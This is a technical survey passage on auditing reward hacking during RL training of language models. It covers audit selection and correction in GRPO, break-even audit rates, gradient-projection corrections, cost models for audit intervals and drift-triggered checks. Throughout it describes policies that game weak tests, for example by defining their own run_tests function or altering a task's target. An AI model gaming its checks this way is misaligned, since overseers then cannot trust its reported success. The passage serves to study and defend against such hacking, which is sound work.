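Developers who can check only some responses must choose which ones to check and what reward to give a response that a check exposes as a hack. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, call these choices *selection* and *correction*, and compared combinations of them in GRPO training on programming tasks. Their proxy reward is a weak automatic test that runs on every response, and their check is a stronger test that they run only on responses that passed the weak one. Much of their reasoning about advantages also applies to learned reward models, but none of their experiments used one.

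### What reward a caught hack should get

Suppose a response that passes the weak test earns $a = 3.5$ and one that fails earns $b = 0.5$. In a group of 16 responses, four are hacks that pass and twelve fail. The obvious correction gives a caught hack 0.5, the same as any other failure. Li and colleagues also tried a *reflected penalty*, $c = 2b - a = -2.5$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. The table shows what happens if developers catch all four hacks. The advantages are centred but not divided by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO.

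| | No audit | Caught hacks get 0.5 | Caught hacks get −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward of the group | 1.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of each hack | +2.25 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Advantage of each failure | −0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |

With the obvious correction, training on an audited group no longer reinforces hacking, but it doesn't discourage it either, so nothing offsets the positive advantages that hacks still earn in unaudited groups. The reflected penalty discourages hacking as strongly as the uncorrected reward would have encouraged it.

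Random checks must catch a certain share of the hacks before training stops reinforcing them. Li and colleagues do not calculate this share, but it follows from simple arithmetic. If developers check each hack with probability $p$, its expected reward is $a - p(a-c)$. In a group of hacks and failures, the expected advantage of a hack reaches zero when this equals $b$, which gives a break-even audit rate of

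$$p^* = \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

The break-even rate under the reflected penalty is one half, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. If caught hacks get $b$ instead, the rate is 1, so even checking every response only cancels the push toward hacking. A heavier penalty of −11.5 lowers the rate to $3/15$, or 20%. Correct responses also lower it, because they raise the average that hacks are compared with. If four of the twelve other responses were correct, the twelve would average 1.5, and the break-even rate under the reflected penalty would be $(3.5-1.5)/6$, or one third.

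These rates assume centred advantages. Li and colleagues prove that the expected update then depends only on each hack's audit rate multiplied by the size of its reward cut. A large cut applied rarely can therefore have the same average effect as a small cut applied often, though it makes individual updates noisier. Dividing by the standard deviation breaks this equivalence. When developers check every pass in a group that contains only hacks and failures, the advantages are practically the same for any penalty below $b$. If they check such groups at random, the break-even rate is therefore one half, and a heavier penalty does not lower it.

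### Why groups with few passes come first

Li and colleagues could check about a third of the passing responses, which is below the break-even rate of one half. If they spread those checks evenly over groups of hacks and failures, hacks would still have a positive expected advantage in every group. The same number of checks can be more effective if developers concentrate them where uncaught hacks gain the most.

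When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a pass in a group with $k$ passes among $K$ responses has the advantage

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

provided all the failures earn the same reward. In a group of 16, a hack that is the only pass has an advantage of 3.75. With four passes the figure is 1.68, with twelve it is 0.56, and with sixteen it is zero. If all the passes are hacks, a check in a group with one pass therefore does nearly seven times as much to reverse the push as a check in a group with twelve.

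Li and colleagues built a selection rule on this fact. They sort the groups by number of passes and check every pass in the group with the fewest, then move to the next group until the budget runs out. Suppose four groups have 2, 4, 10 and 14 passes and the budget is a third of the 30 passes, or 10 checks. They check all six passes in the first two groups. The remaining four checks cannot cover the third group, so they check that whole group with probability 0.4, which makes the expected number of checks 10. Because the budget is a share of the passes, the number of checks falls if training removes hacks and fewer responses pass.

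The paper proves that this order leaves the least total advantage on hacks of any rule that selects whole groups by pass count and uses a fixed penalty. The proof assumes that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of passes rises, which may not hold in groups that mix hacks with correct answers. On 72 saved training snapshots, each scored in two ways, the order was still the best in 123 of 144 cases and extremely close to the best in the other 21.

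### Results in two coding environments

In the LeetCode environment, the policy writes a solution to a programming problem. The weak test accepts the solution if it passes the problem's tests, but if the policy writes its own `run_tests` function, the grader runs that instead. A hack is a response that passes this way but fails the problem's tests. Li and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-4B for which 24% of training responses were already hacks. They trained it for 40 more steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step. The budget was 33% of passes. The table gives percentages of all responses in the last ten steps, as ranges over three runs with different random seeds.

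| Selection and correction | Hacks | Define their own tests | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit (one run) | 53.4 | 98.3 | 37.0 |
| Single responses at random, reflected penalty | 45.6–55.8 | 90.9–93.0 | 29.1–40.4 |
| Whole groups at random, reflected penalty | 36.3–51.7 | 83.7–94.5 | 32.6–43.4 |
| Groups with fewest passes first, reflected penalty | 0.0–0.2 | 0.1–0.4 | 34.2–41.8 |
| All passes checked, caught hacks get $b$ | 1.4–21.1 | 1.8–43.0 | 32.5–40.8 |
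| All passes checked, reflected penalty | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 | 35.2–43.9 |

Checking the low-pass groups first nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps, while hacking grew under random group order with the same penalty and budget rule. The low-pass rule also needed 53% as many checks, because its budget shrank as hacks became less common. Part of its advantage is that each check is more likely to catch a hack. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of its checks did, compared with 44% to 46% under random group order.

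The reward given to a caught hack matters as much as the choice of which responses to check. In single runs that checked eight groups per step, choosing the groups with the fewest passes left hacking at 46% late in training when caught hacks got the ordinary failure reward, no better than the 42% left by choosing groups at random. With the reflected penalty, choosing the groups with the fewest passes reduced hacking to 0.04%. Even checking every pass did not reliably eliminate hacks when they got the failure reward. One reason is that a correct solution that defines its own tests still passes the check and earns the full reward, so the model keeps defining its own tests, which produces a hack whenever its solution is wrong.

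Hacking did not reduce the share of correct solutions in LeetCode, evidently because most hacks replaced solutions that would have failed anyway. It did more harm in the second environment, Countdown-Code, where the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy writes both a solution file and a test file, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own solution. Li and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a budget of 28%. In one pair of runs, late hacking was 50% with random group order and 0.08% with low-pass groups first. The low-pass policy also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems.

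The low-pass rule still needs enough checks. In LeetCode, a budget of 10% left late hacking at 40% and 45% in two runs, while 20% reduced it to 0.1% and 0.3%. With the 10% budget and a penalty of −11.5, hacking fell to 2% after 16 to 20 steps, but climbed to 10% by the end of the run and to 45% within ten further steps. Multiplying the change in the audited groups' advantages by 3.1 worked much better, with late hacking at 0.04% in the only run. This fits the arithmetic above, because the division largely cancels a heavier penalty but not a factor applied after it.

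The rule may also work less well once hacking has spread, because it relies on low-pass groups containing a large share of the hacks. In the runs where caught hacks got only the failure reward, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to over 80%. When training started from a later LeetCode checkpoint with a 20% checking budget, late hacking was still 31%, even though low-pass groups were checked first.

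### Unbiased corrections and their noise

The low-pass rule is biased, because groups with many passes seldom receive a check and their hacks keep their rewards. Developers could instead check responses at random and enlarge each correction in inverse proportion to the audit rate, the same weighting used earlier to estimate a reward model's average error. At a 28% audit rate in Countdown-Code, where a pass earns 1.2 and the reflected penalty is −0.8, a caught hack would get

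$$1.2 + \frac{-0.8 - 1.2}{0.28} = -5.94$$

Averaged over caught and uncaught cases, a hack's reward is then −0.8, as in a full audit.

This scheme saturates when advantages are divided by the standard deviation. It misses about 2.6 hacks for every one it catches, so the push against a caught hack must be strong enough to offset the missed ones. But however large the penalty, a normalised advantage can never fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, which is −2.47 in a group of eight. The penalty also lowers the group's mean, which raises the advantages of the uncaught hacks. In a group of four hacks and four failures where the audit catches one hack, the caught hack gets −2.42, each uncaught hack +0.59 and each failure +0.17. Averaged across all possible audits of that group, the push on hacks is slightly positive, whereas a full audit would make it strongly negative. In single training runs, late hacking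 was 19% with the division and 0.8% without it.

A correction at the group level avoids saturation. Li and colleagues attribute it to Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman (2026), who described it in a blog post, *Audit the group, not the patch*. For each audited group, it computes the normalised advantages with and without the audit, divides the change by the audit rate, and adds the result to the unaudited advantages. In the 16-response group above, a hack has a normalised advantage of +1.68 without an audit and −1.68 after one. If developers check a third of such groups, the hack gets −8.39 when they check its group and +1.68 when they do not. The average is the desired −1.68, but no single update is close to that value.

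That noise appears to be harmful. The table compares the methods in Countdown-Code, all with the reflected penalty. The figures for hacking and checks are from the first run, and the accuracy column gives the range over three runs unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Late hacking | Checks | Held-out accuracy against low-pass rule, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-pass groups first | 0.08% | 1,403 | – |
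| All passes checked | 0.12% | 5,089 | −2.2 to +2.1 |
| Inverse weighting of single responses, no division | 0.82% | 1,341 | −11.8 to −6.1 |
| Group-level correction, equal audit rates | 2.19% | 1,429 | −11.5 to −8.0 |
| Group-level correction, higher rates for low-pass groups | 0.27% | 1,498 | −1.2 (one run) |
| Whole groups at random, no weighting | 50.12% | 2,368 | −5.3 (one run) |

Both unbiased methods suppressed hacking but produced less accurate policies. The group-level correction's expected update matches that of a full audit, which lost almost no accuracy, so Li and colleagues attribute the correction's loss to randomness and to how it distributes its checks. Changing the audit rates recovered most of the accuracy, though they tried this only once. Some policies also wrote answers that exceeded the length limit, but doubling the limit for those answers hardly changed the accuracy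 gaps. In LeetCode, the group-level correction did about as well as the low-pass rule, but even widespread hacking barely changes accuracy there, so that comparison would be unlikely to reveal a loss.

Sakib and colleagues' blog post recommends the opposite of the low-pass rule. According to Li and colleagues, Sakib's team studied fixed records of coding agents, without training a policy, and checked groups with more passes first to reduce the variance of the estimated training signal. Li and colleagues wanted to change the policy, so they started with the groups where an uncaught hack has the largest effect.

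The difference in aims does not fully explain the conflict. When Li and colleagues chose audit rates to reduce variance on their own data, the rates still fell as the number of passes rose. A short calculation may explain why. A group audited with probability $q$ contributes variance in proportion to $D(1-q)/q$, where $D$ is the squared change that an audit would make to its advantages. If each check takes the same effort, total variance is lowest when $q$ is proportional to $\sqrt{D/k}$, where $k$ is the number of passes in the group. For normalised groups containing only hacks and failures, the reflected penalty gives the same $D$ whatever the number of passes, so groups with fewer passes should have higher audit rates. If checking a whole group took the same effort regardless of its size, only $D$ would matter, and groups with more passes should have higher rates if they contained hacks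 more often. The best rates therefore depend on where the hacks are and how the effort of auditing a group varies with the number of checks, both of which developers could measure in a small pilot audit.

### Predicting whether an audit design will work

Li and colleagues also tried to predict the outcome of training before it began. They took responses to about 1,000 prompts from the starting policy, labelled all the hacks, and calculated the total advantage that hacks would have under a given audit design:

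$$J = \sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i \in \text{hacks}} A_i$$

A negative total means that training should suppress hacking (defined as late hacking below 2%). A positive total means that hacking should persist at 10% or more. The sign correctly predicted the outcome of 33 of 39 runs. Of the 16 predictions recorded before training, 13 held, and the other three runs ended between the two thresholds.

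The predictions have a good record, but many of the runs repeat the same design with a different seed, and the paper does not compare the predictions with a simpler rule. The size of $J$ was also a poor guide to which design is better. One method checked only part of each group and had a more negative $J$ than the low-pass rule throughout training, yet its late hacking rate was 48%, compared with 31% for the low-pass rule. This may be because partial checks add noise by penalising some hacks in a group but not similar ones, though the researchers could not confirm this. Labelling the starting responses also takes many checks. A set of 1,000 groups in Countdown-Code took 5,250, over three times as many as a training run with the low-pass rule.

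Both environments involve small models and just 40 training steps, and hacking was already common at the start. Li and colleagues did not test whether it returns in longer training. The stronger test took few resources to run in both environments, so the limited budget was a design choice. They also assumed that the test makes no mistakes, and they acknowledge that training would push the policy towards any errors the test misses.

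### Correcting the update instead of the reward

Moya and colleagues leave the reward unchanged and add a correction to the parameter update. Developers can use the hacks their checks catch to estimate the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Moving the parameters in the opposite direction makes hacks rarer, but it may also make correct responses rarer, because the two share parameters. *Projected audit correction* prevents this by removing the part of the correction that would change the overall pass rate. If hacks become less likely and the pass rate stays the same, correct responses must become more likely.

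An example with two parameters shows the difference. Let the gradient of the pass rate be $(2, 0)$ and the gradient of the hack probability be $(1, 1)$. The gradient of the probability of a correct response is the first minus the second, $(1, -1)$. Ordinary training moves along $(2, 0)$, which raises the probabilities of hacks and correct responses at a rate of 2 each. Subtracting $\lambda(1,1)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the correction, would lower the rate for hacks by $2\lambda$ and leave the rate for correct responses at 2. The projected correction subtracts $\lambda(0,1)$, which changes the rate for hacks to $2-\lambda$ and the rate for correct responses to $2+\lambda$, so hacks decline once $\lambda$ exceeds 2.

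In general, with $g$ for the gradient of the pass rate, $h$ for that of the hack probability and $h_\perp$ for the part of $h$ at right angles to $g$, hacks decline and correct responses increase if

$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2 > h \cdot g$$

The guarantee assumes exact gradients, checks that cover all hacks, and a weak test that never rejects a correct response. Partial audits can also work if the hacks they catch point in roughly the same direction as the rest. In a simulation with a fixed set of audited responses, auditing a small share left many hacks, and auditing a larger share removed nearly all of them.

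Moya and colleagues tested the correction on their digit-conversion task, where training without audits had left 2.2% of responses correct. With the correction and checks on a random quarter of passing responses, 95.2% of responses were correct. Checking all passing responses raised this to 97.2%. Checking a quarter took an average of 72 checks per run, out of 320 sampled responses.

The result is strong evidence for auditing and weaker evidence for the projection. Without the projection, the quarter audit reached 96.1% and the full audit reached 98.4%. The projection mainly sped up the improvement. After five rounds of full auditing, 85% of responses were correct with the projection and 66% without it. The task also has only one obvious hack, copying a wrong hint, so a few checks are enough to find its direction.

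The method did badly in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues report that the original version ruined the policy within one step when they trained all of its parameters. After they adapted it to their optimiser, late hacking reached 65%, compared with 15% without the projection. They attribute this to ordinary updates that continue to reward hacks at full strength, while the projected correction may not oppose those updates directly. A single run with a modified method doesn't refute the original, but it shows that a guarantee for exact gradients may not hold in ordinary training.

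### Choosing which answers to buy

Sometimes a check takes a lot of work because nobody has worked out the right answer yet. Once the answer exists, comparing responses to it takes almost no work, and the same answer determines the reward for every response to that prompt. Developers therefore choose which prompts to check instead of which individual responses. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in mathematics, using a proxy reward that treats the policy's most common answer to a question as correct. Training on this reward makes the policy more confident in its own mistakes, a weakness similar to those of reward models and tests, although the proxy is neither.

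They measure the value of buying an answer by the *Corrective Advantage Gap*,

$$s = \lVert A - \tilde A \rVert_2$$

where $\tilde A$ lists the advantages under the proxy reward, and $A$ lists those under the true answer. Suppose five of eight responses answer 12 and three answer 15. The proxy treats 12 as correct and gives those responses advantages of +0.77, while the other three get −1.29. If 12 is right, the gap is zero and buying the answer changes nothing. If neither is right, the true advantages are all zero and the gap is 2.83. If 15 is right, every advantage has the wrong sign and the gap is 5.66, the largest possible in a group of eight. The proxy would then train the policy in exactly the wrong direction.

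Developers cannot calculate the gap before buying the answer, so Wang and colleagues trained two small classifiers during the run, using the answers bought so far. The classifiers use features such as the spread of answers, response lengths and the policy's internal activations. One estimates whether the most common answer to a prompt is right, and the method keeps the prompts that look most reliable without buying their answers. The other predicts the gap for the remaining prompts. The method buys answers where the predicted gap is largest and drops the other prompts from training. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests with a budget of 20% of the answers.

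| Training signal | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Answers bought at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Answers bought by true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| Answers bought by predicted gap, doubtful prompts dropped | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All true answers | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The version with predicted gaps did better than the one with true gaps, which can only be because it also dropped doubtful prompts. The methods in the rows above it kept training on every wrong majority answer they had not corrected. In a separate comparison, the other selection methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the bought answers. Good selection helps, but removing rewards that are probably wrong seems to matter at least as much.

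Li and colleagues tried the true gap as a selection rule in Countdown-Code. It matched the low-pass rule on hacking and accuracy with 648 checks instead of 1,403, mainly by skipping groups in which a check would change nothing. The rule can't be used in practice because it needs the labels in advance, but the difference suggests how many checks a good predictor might avoid. Dropping unaudited groups worked less well in Countdown-Code. It suppressed hacking, but the policy drifted towards long responses, and 34% of its held-out responses contained no answer.

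Developers can also choose prompts before training. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks unlabelled questions by the model's uncertainty, labels a small sample across the ranking, and uses the results to decide which other questions need an answer. This reduces labelling costs but cannot respond to a hack that appears later in training.

### What would carry over to a reward model

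A learned reward model has no fixed reward for failing, so the reflected penalty needs a new reference point. For groups that mix hacks with correct answers, Li and colleagues use the average reward $m$ of the other responses, which changes a caught hack's reward from $a$ to $2m - a$. The same formula works for graded scores. Suppose a hack scores 0.9 and three sound responses score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The three average 0.6, so the hack's score becomes 0.3. Its centred advantage changes from +0.225 to −0.225, and the sound responses keep their order and spacing.

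The paper proves this for hacks that all earn the same reward, but the algebra also holds when their scores differ, as long as developers catch every hack in the group. The most overrated hack then gets the lowest reward. A failing response that already scores below $m$ should keep its score, because reflection would raise it. Finding every hack requires checking all the high-scoring responses in a group, which takes more work with a reward model because there is no weak test to rule some of them out.

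The break-even audit rate has a similar form. For a hack with score $s$ and penalty $c$, it is

$$\frac{s - m}{s - c}$$

if the advantages are centred. A hack that scores only slightly above the others needs few checks, and one with a large lead needs many. An uncaught hack may also do more damage than under a weak test, since it can outrank a correct response.

Selection by pass count does not carry over directly to reward models. Every response's advantage can be calculated from the reward model's scores before any check, so developers could check the highest advantages first. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the highest advantages similar across groups. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best of 16 responses typically lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean in any group. In pass-or-fail groups of 16 that contain both outcomes, the advantage of a pass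 ranges from 0.25 to 3.75, which makes it much clearer which groups to check first. A predictor trained on earlier checks, like the one Wang and colleagues used, might find overrated responses better than the advantage alone.

Li and colleagues could ignore responses that failed the weak test because every correct response passes it in their setup. But a reward model also gives some correct responses low scores, so some of the checking budget has to go to low-scoring responses. When one of these passes the check, the correction has to raise its reward, but no experiment here tested by how much.

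## How often to check, and what it costs

More frequent checks find reward hacking sooner, but each one takes money, computing time or a person's attention. The right frequency depends on how much of these a check uses, how long it delays training, and how much harm the hacking does before a check catches it.

### The price of a check

Running an existing test on a short program takes little time compared with generating the program. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared several rewards for a code model. Replacing test execution with a static check, which inspects code without running it, cut the time per rollout from 29.3 to 26.5 seconds. Reward models can also be fast. The one Zhu, Zhou and colleagues built in *CodeScaler* (2026) scores a program in a single pass through the network. Choosing among candidate programs with it took a tenth as long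 as with unit-test methods, but those methods also write the tests, so the ratio overstates how long it takes to run them.

Strong checks can also take up most of a training step. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained image generators on their own judgements of whether images matched their prompts. A training step took 2.5 seconds with that reward alone, 7.4 seconds when three external models scored every image instead, and 10.4 seconds when a larger judge did. These external scorers are learned models, not programs that test a constraint.

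If an audit needs fresh responses, generating them adds to its cost. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a cost of $14.28 for 38,871 calls to a small commercial model, or about 0.04 cents each. The three main audits in *Phantom Gains* (2026) took about 600,000 responses each and cost $1,465 in total, or 0.08 cents per response. Sampling cost more than training in that study because detecting small changes took 128 responses to each of 1,163 problems at four checkpoints. Auditing rollouts already produced during training avoids this expense.

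Tests are often harder to create than to run. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on 24,000 programming problems with carefully verified tests, which averaged 14.4 on their benchmarks, and another on nearly twice as much data with synthetic tests, which averaged 11.5. Developers pay for a good test only once, but they must pay an expert for each essay reviewed.

Waiting for a test to finish also costs money. If a machine that rents for $20 an hour sits idle for 2.8 seconds while a test runs, the wait costs about 1.6 cents, which may be more than the test itself. Developers can avoid the wait by running tests alongside training, but the policy then keeps changing while the tests run.

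Some checks take so little effort that they can run on every output, so only those that take more effort need a schedule. Zhu and colleagues, for example, parse every program and give zero reward to code with invalid syntax, so their reward model never scores it.

### A model of the audit interval

A simple model shows the tradeoff between the cost of audits and the cost of undetected hacking. The model is not from the cited studies, and its inputs are invented. Developers run an audit every $m$ training steps, with $n$ checks that cost $c$ each. Hacking begins in any step with probability $q$ and then costs $L$ per step until an audit catches it. Each audit has probability $d$ of doing so. If developers respond to a hack by returning to an earlier checkpoint, $L$ could be the price of repeating one training step.

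Hacking begins, on average, halfway between two audits, so the next audit comes $m/2$ steps later. On average $1/d - 1$ audits miss the hack, and each miss adds $m$ steps. The expected delay is therefore $m(1/d - 1/2)$, and the total cost per training step is approximately

$$C(m) = \frac{nc}{m} + qLm\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The first term is the price of auditing and the second is the harm from undetected hacking. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

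$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{nc}{qL\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

Suppose an audit consists of 50 checks at $0.20 each, and hacking begins with probability 0.001 per step and then costs $50 per step. If hacks make up 5% of responses once hacking begins, 50 random checks have a 92% chance of including at least one. The best interval between audits is then about 18 steps, and the total cost is $1.08 per step, half for audits and half for harm. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example at a time.

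| Change | Best interval, in steps | Total cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | $1.08 |
| Check costs $0.80 | 37.0 | $2.16 |
| Check costs $0.002 | 1.9 | $0.11 |
| Hacking begins four times as often, or costs $200 per step | 9.3 | $2.16 |
| Hacks are 1% of responses, same loss | 9.9 | $2.02 |
| Hacks are 1% of responses, loss of $10 per step | 22.2 | $0.90 |
| 10 checks per audit | 4.5 | $0.89 |
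| Each audit has an extra fixed cost of $10 | 26.2 | $1.53 |

The best interval between audits is shorter for rarer hacks if they do as much harm as common ones, but longer if their harm shrinks in proportion to their frequency. Small, frequent audits cost less than large, rare ones because they spread the same number of checks over time and catch a hack earlier. But a fixed cost per audit reverses this. If reading each audit's results takes $10 worth of someone's time, audits of 10 checks cost $2.19 per step at their best interval, compared with $1.53 for audits of 50.

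Nobody knows $q$ or $L$ precisely before a run, but the interval doesn't have to be exact. An interval twice or half the best one raises the total by only 25%. Because the formula for the interval takes a square root, a fourfold error in $q$ or $L$ changes the interval by only a factor of two. If audits run alongside training and the verdicts arrive five steps late, the delay adds $5qL$, or $0.25 per step, without changing the best interval.

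Manufacturers have long used cost models of this kind to decide how often to inspect a production line. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) credits Duncan (1956) with the first such model for control charts, which plot samples over time to show when a process goes wrong. In one example from *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), the best sampling interval likewise gets longer as samples get more expensive, and more frequent sampling is always better when samples are free.

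The model assumes that a check can detect the hack. If the hack passes the check, $d$ is zero and no schedule helps. The model also assumes that developers recognise a hack among ordinary failures, which makes the 92% figure optimistic, and that catching the hack ends the harm. It therefore suits audits that raise an alarm. If the audits themselves have to suppress hacking by correcting rewards, there is also a minimum frequency. Li and colleagues found that checking 10% of passes failed but checking 20% worked.

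### When hacking grows between audits

The least realistic assumption is that the loss per step stays constant. Training reinforces a successful hack, so the harm usually grows. In the run by Li and colleagues in which hacking returned, it doubled about every five steps.

Suppose the loss starts at $L$ and grows at a rate $g$, so that it is $Le^{gt}$ after $t$ steps. The expected loss from one outbreak becomes

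$$\frac{L}{g}\left[\frac{e^{gm}-1}{gm}\cdot\frac{d}{1-(1-d)e^{gm}} - 1\right]$$

With the original inputs, the best interval falls from 18 steps to about 12 if the loss doubles every ten steps, and to about 9 if it doubles every five. Unlike the simpler model, this formula gives a finite expected loss only if $(1-d)e^{gm}$ is less than 1. With a five-step doubling time, the loss grows thirteenfold over an interval of 18.5 steps, and an audit misses the hack about one time in thirteen. Each further miss is thirteen times less likely but leads to thirteen times the harm, so the expected loss has no upper bound.

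The formula overstates the danger, because real losses stop growing when the run ends and hacks become easier to find as they spread. Fast growth still favours frequent audits, even if each is less thorough.

### Why a learner might stop paying for checks

In the audit model, checks remain worth buying throughout training. A related theory reaches the opposite conclusion. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that receive a reward for every action but see it only if they pay a *query cost*. The simplest case is a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms, whose average rewards it does not know. Over $n$ rounds its expected regret is

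$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best arm, $R_t$ the reward received in round $t$, $c$ the query cost, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the learner pays to see the reward and 0 otherwise.

Adding a cost for each reward observation raises a bandit learner's worst-case regret over $n$ rounds from order $n^{1/2}$ to order $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000. The increase comes from the observations needed to tell similar arms apart. If two arms' average rewards differ by $\Delta$, the learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ observations to tell which is better. Without a query cost, each try of the worse arm adds only $\Delta$ to regret, so learning which arm is better adds about $1/\Delta$. Never learning it adds up to $n\Delta$. These two amounts are equal at $\Delta = n^{-1/2}$,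 where each is $n^{1/2}$. With a query cost $c$, every observation adds $c$ however similar the arms are, so learning which is better adds $c/\Delta^2$. This equals $n\Delta$ at $\Delta = (c/n)^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of $c^{1/3}n^{2/3}$.

An observation is worth buying if the expected improvement in later choices exceeds its price. This *value of information* is hard to calculate because observations work together. One more result seldom changes which arm looks best, so a learner that values each query separately will stop too early. Krueger and colleagues instead estimate how many queries in a row, $\hat m$, would make the second-best arm look as good as the best. Their learner keeps querying while

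$$c\,\hat m < \alpha \times (\text{expected regret from committing now})$$

where $\alpha$ is a tuning constant. In simulations the method never quite beat the best alternative, but it held up better across different query costs. The same reasoning applies to audits. A single check among 50 rarely changes a decision, so developers should compare the price of the whole audit with the value of what it might reveal.

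The best strategy in such a bandit is to query for a while and then stop for good. If the learner skips a query, it enters the next round with the same information and fewer rounds left to use anything new. The value of a query can only have fallen, so if it wasn't worth making before, it won't be worth making later.

That argument assumes that each arm's rewards follow a fixed distribution. During training, the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses, so earlier checks become outdated. In the audit model, the chance that hacking has begun since a clean audit is 1.8% after 18 steps, 18% after 200 and 63% after 1,000. As training continues without an audit, fewer steps remain to benefit from one, but uncertainty grows, and for most of the run the second effect is larger. The bandit argument applies only near the end. If the last audit was 18 steps ago, another one saves more than its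 $10 price only if about 12 or more steps remain. With fewer steps left, a final audit may still be worthwhile if people will use the policy after training, because the harm from hacking would continue.

Chen and Pan measured how quickly such information can go out of date. They compared a frozen copy of the generator's own judge with the three external scorers on images from the current policy. The rank correlation fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the policy moved away from its starting point. They also updated the judge five times on new images it had labelled itself. Agreement recovered briefly after each update, but the peak fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over the five rounds, so a judge that learns only from its own labels cannot replace outside checks.

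### Fixed schedules, shares of passes and drift triggers

Under a fixed schedule, audits run at regular intervals regardless of what happens in training. The effort required is predictable, and random checks at known rates give unbiased estimates of the error at each audit. But audits take as much effort when the risk is low as when it is high.

Li and colleagues set the budget to a fixed share of the responses that pass the weak test. This budget shrinks as training removes hacks, but it depends on all passes, not just the hacks. Suppose a quarter of 256 responses are correct and another quarter are hacks. A budget of one third of the passes allows about 43 checks. If the policy later solves half the problems correctly and no hacks remain, the budget is still 43. It also stays the same if hacks replace correct responses one for one. A learned reward model would need a score threshold to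 define a pass, and a policy that raised all its scores would then raise the budget.

Chen and Pan tested checks triggered by drift. Their generators use some of the same parameters to produce images and to judge them, so training also changes the judge. After 250 steps, Chen and Pan save a frozen copy of the judge, which supplies the reward from then on. The other copy keeps changing, and the gap between the two copies' scores measures drift. A step triggers an audit if its average squared gap, smoothed over time, is high compared with recent steps. The external models then score the three images in the group of 12 that the changing judge overrates most relative to the frozen one. At an audit rate of 1/16 of images, a quarter of steps trigger an audit.

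The table shows results for one generator, Scale-RAE. GenEval and DPG-Bench test how well images match their prompts.

| Audit rate | Method | GenEval | DPG-Bench | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Before training | 0.495 | 76.9 | – |
| 0 | Own judge only | 0.449 | 74.5 | 2.51 |
| 1/32 | Fixed schedule | 0.556 | 79.3 | 2.70 |
| 1/32 | Drift-triggered | 0.575 | 80.1 | 2.72 |
| 1/16 | Fixed schedule | 0.585 | 80.5 | 2.88 |
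| 1/16 | Drift-triggered | 0.602 | 81.3 | 2.91 |
| 1 | Three external scorers | 0.515 | 77.8 | 7.43 |
| 1 | Larger external judge | 0.560 | 79.0 | 10.38 |

Training the generator on its own judgement alone made it worse. When one image in 16 was checked, training improved the generator, and the checks added less than half a second per step. The drift-triggered method beat the fixed schedule at both rates, and Chen and Pan report that its lead grew as checks became less frequent. The methods ranked in the same order on a second generator, Show-o2.

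Several differences besides the audit rate affect these comparisons. The runs at 1/32 and 1/16 also used a richer form of the generator's own reward, which judged versions of each image with added noise. Without it, a fixed schedule at 1/16 scored 0.544 on GenEval. The drift-triggered runs differed from the fixed ones in when they checked images, which images they checked, and how they applied the results to unchecked images. In separate tests at 1/16, each of these features helped on both benchmarks.

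Checking every image did worse than checking one in 16, probably because the external scorers are learned models with errors of their own. When they supplied the whole reward, their scores rose by 1.39 standardised points, compared with 0.34 with the drift trigger at 1/16, but benchmark results were lower, a pattern that resembles ordinary overoptimisation. A reliable program would not have the same weakness, so these results don't suggest a best audit rate for verifiable constraints.

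A language-model policy trained against a separate, frozen reward model has no second copy of its judge to compare. Developers could instead use the KL divergence since the last audit, or a sudden rise in average reward, to trigger audits. These signals show that the policy has changed, but Moya and colleagues' impossibility results imply that they cannot show whether it improved. Looking for strange outputs may not help either, because the images that fooled Chen and Pan's frozen judge remained typical of the original generator, at a distance of 0.345 when 95% of the generator's own samples fall below 0.414.

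Their trigger also compares each step with recent ones, so it shifts a fixed number of checks toward more suspicious steps but does not add checks when the whole run goes wrong. A safer design would keep a minimum schedule of random audits, to cover hacks that cause no visible drift, and add checks when drift exceeds an absolute threshold.

### When checks have different prices

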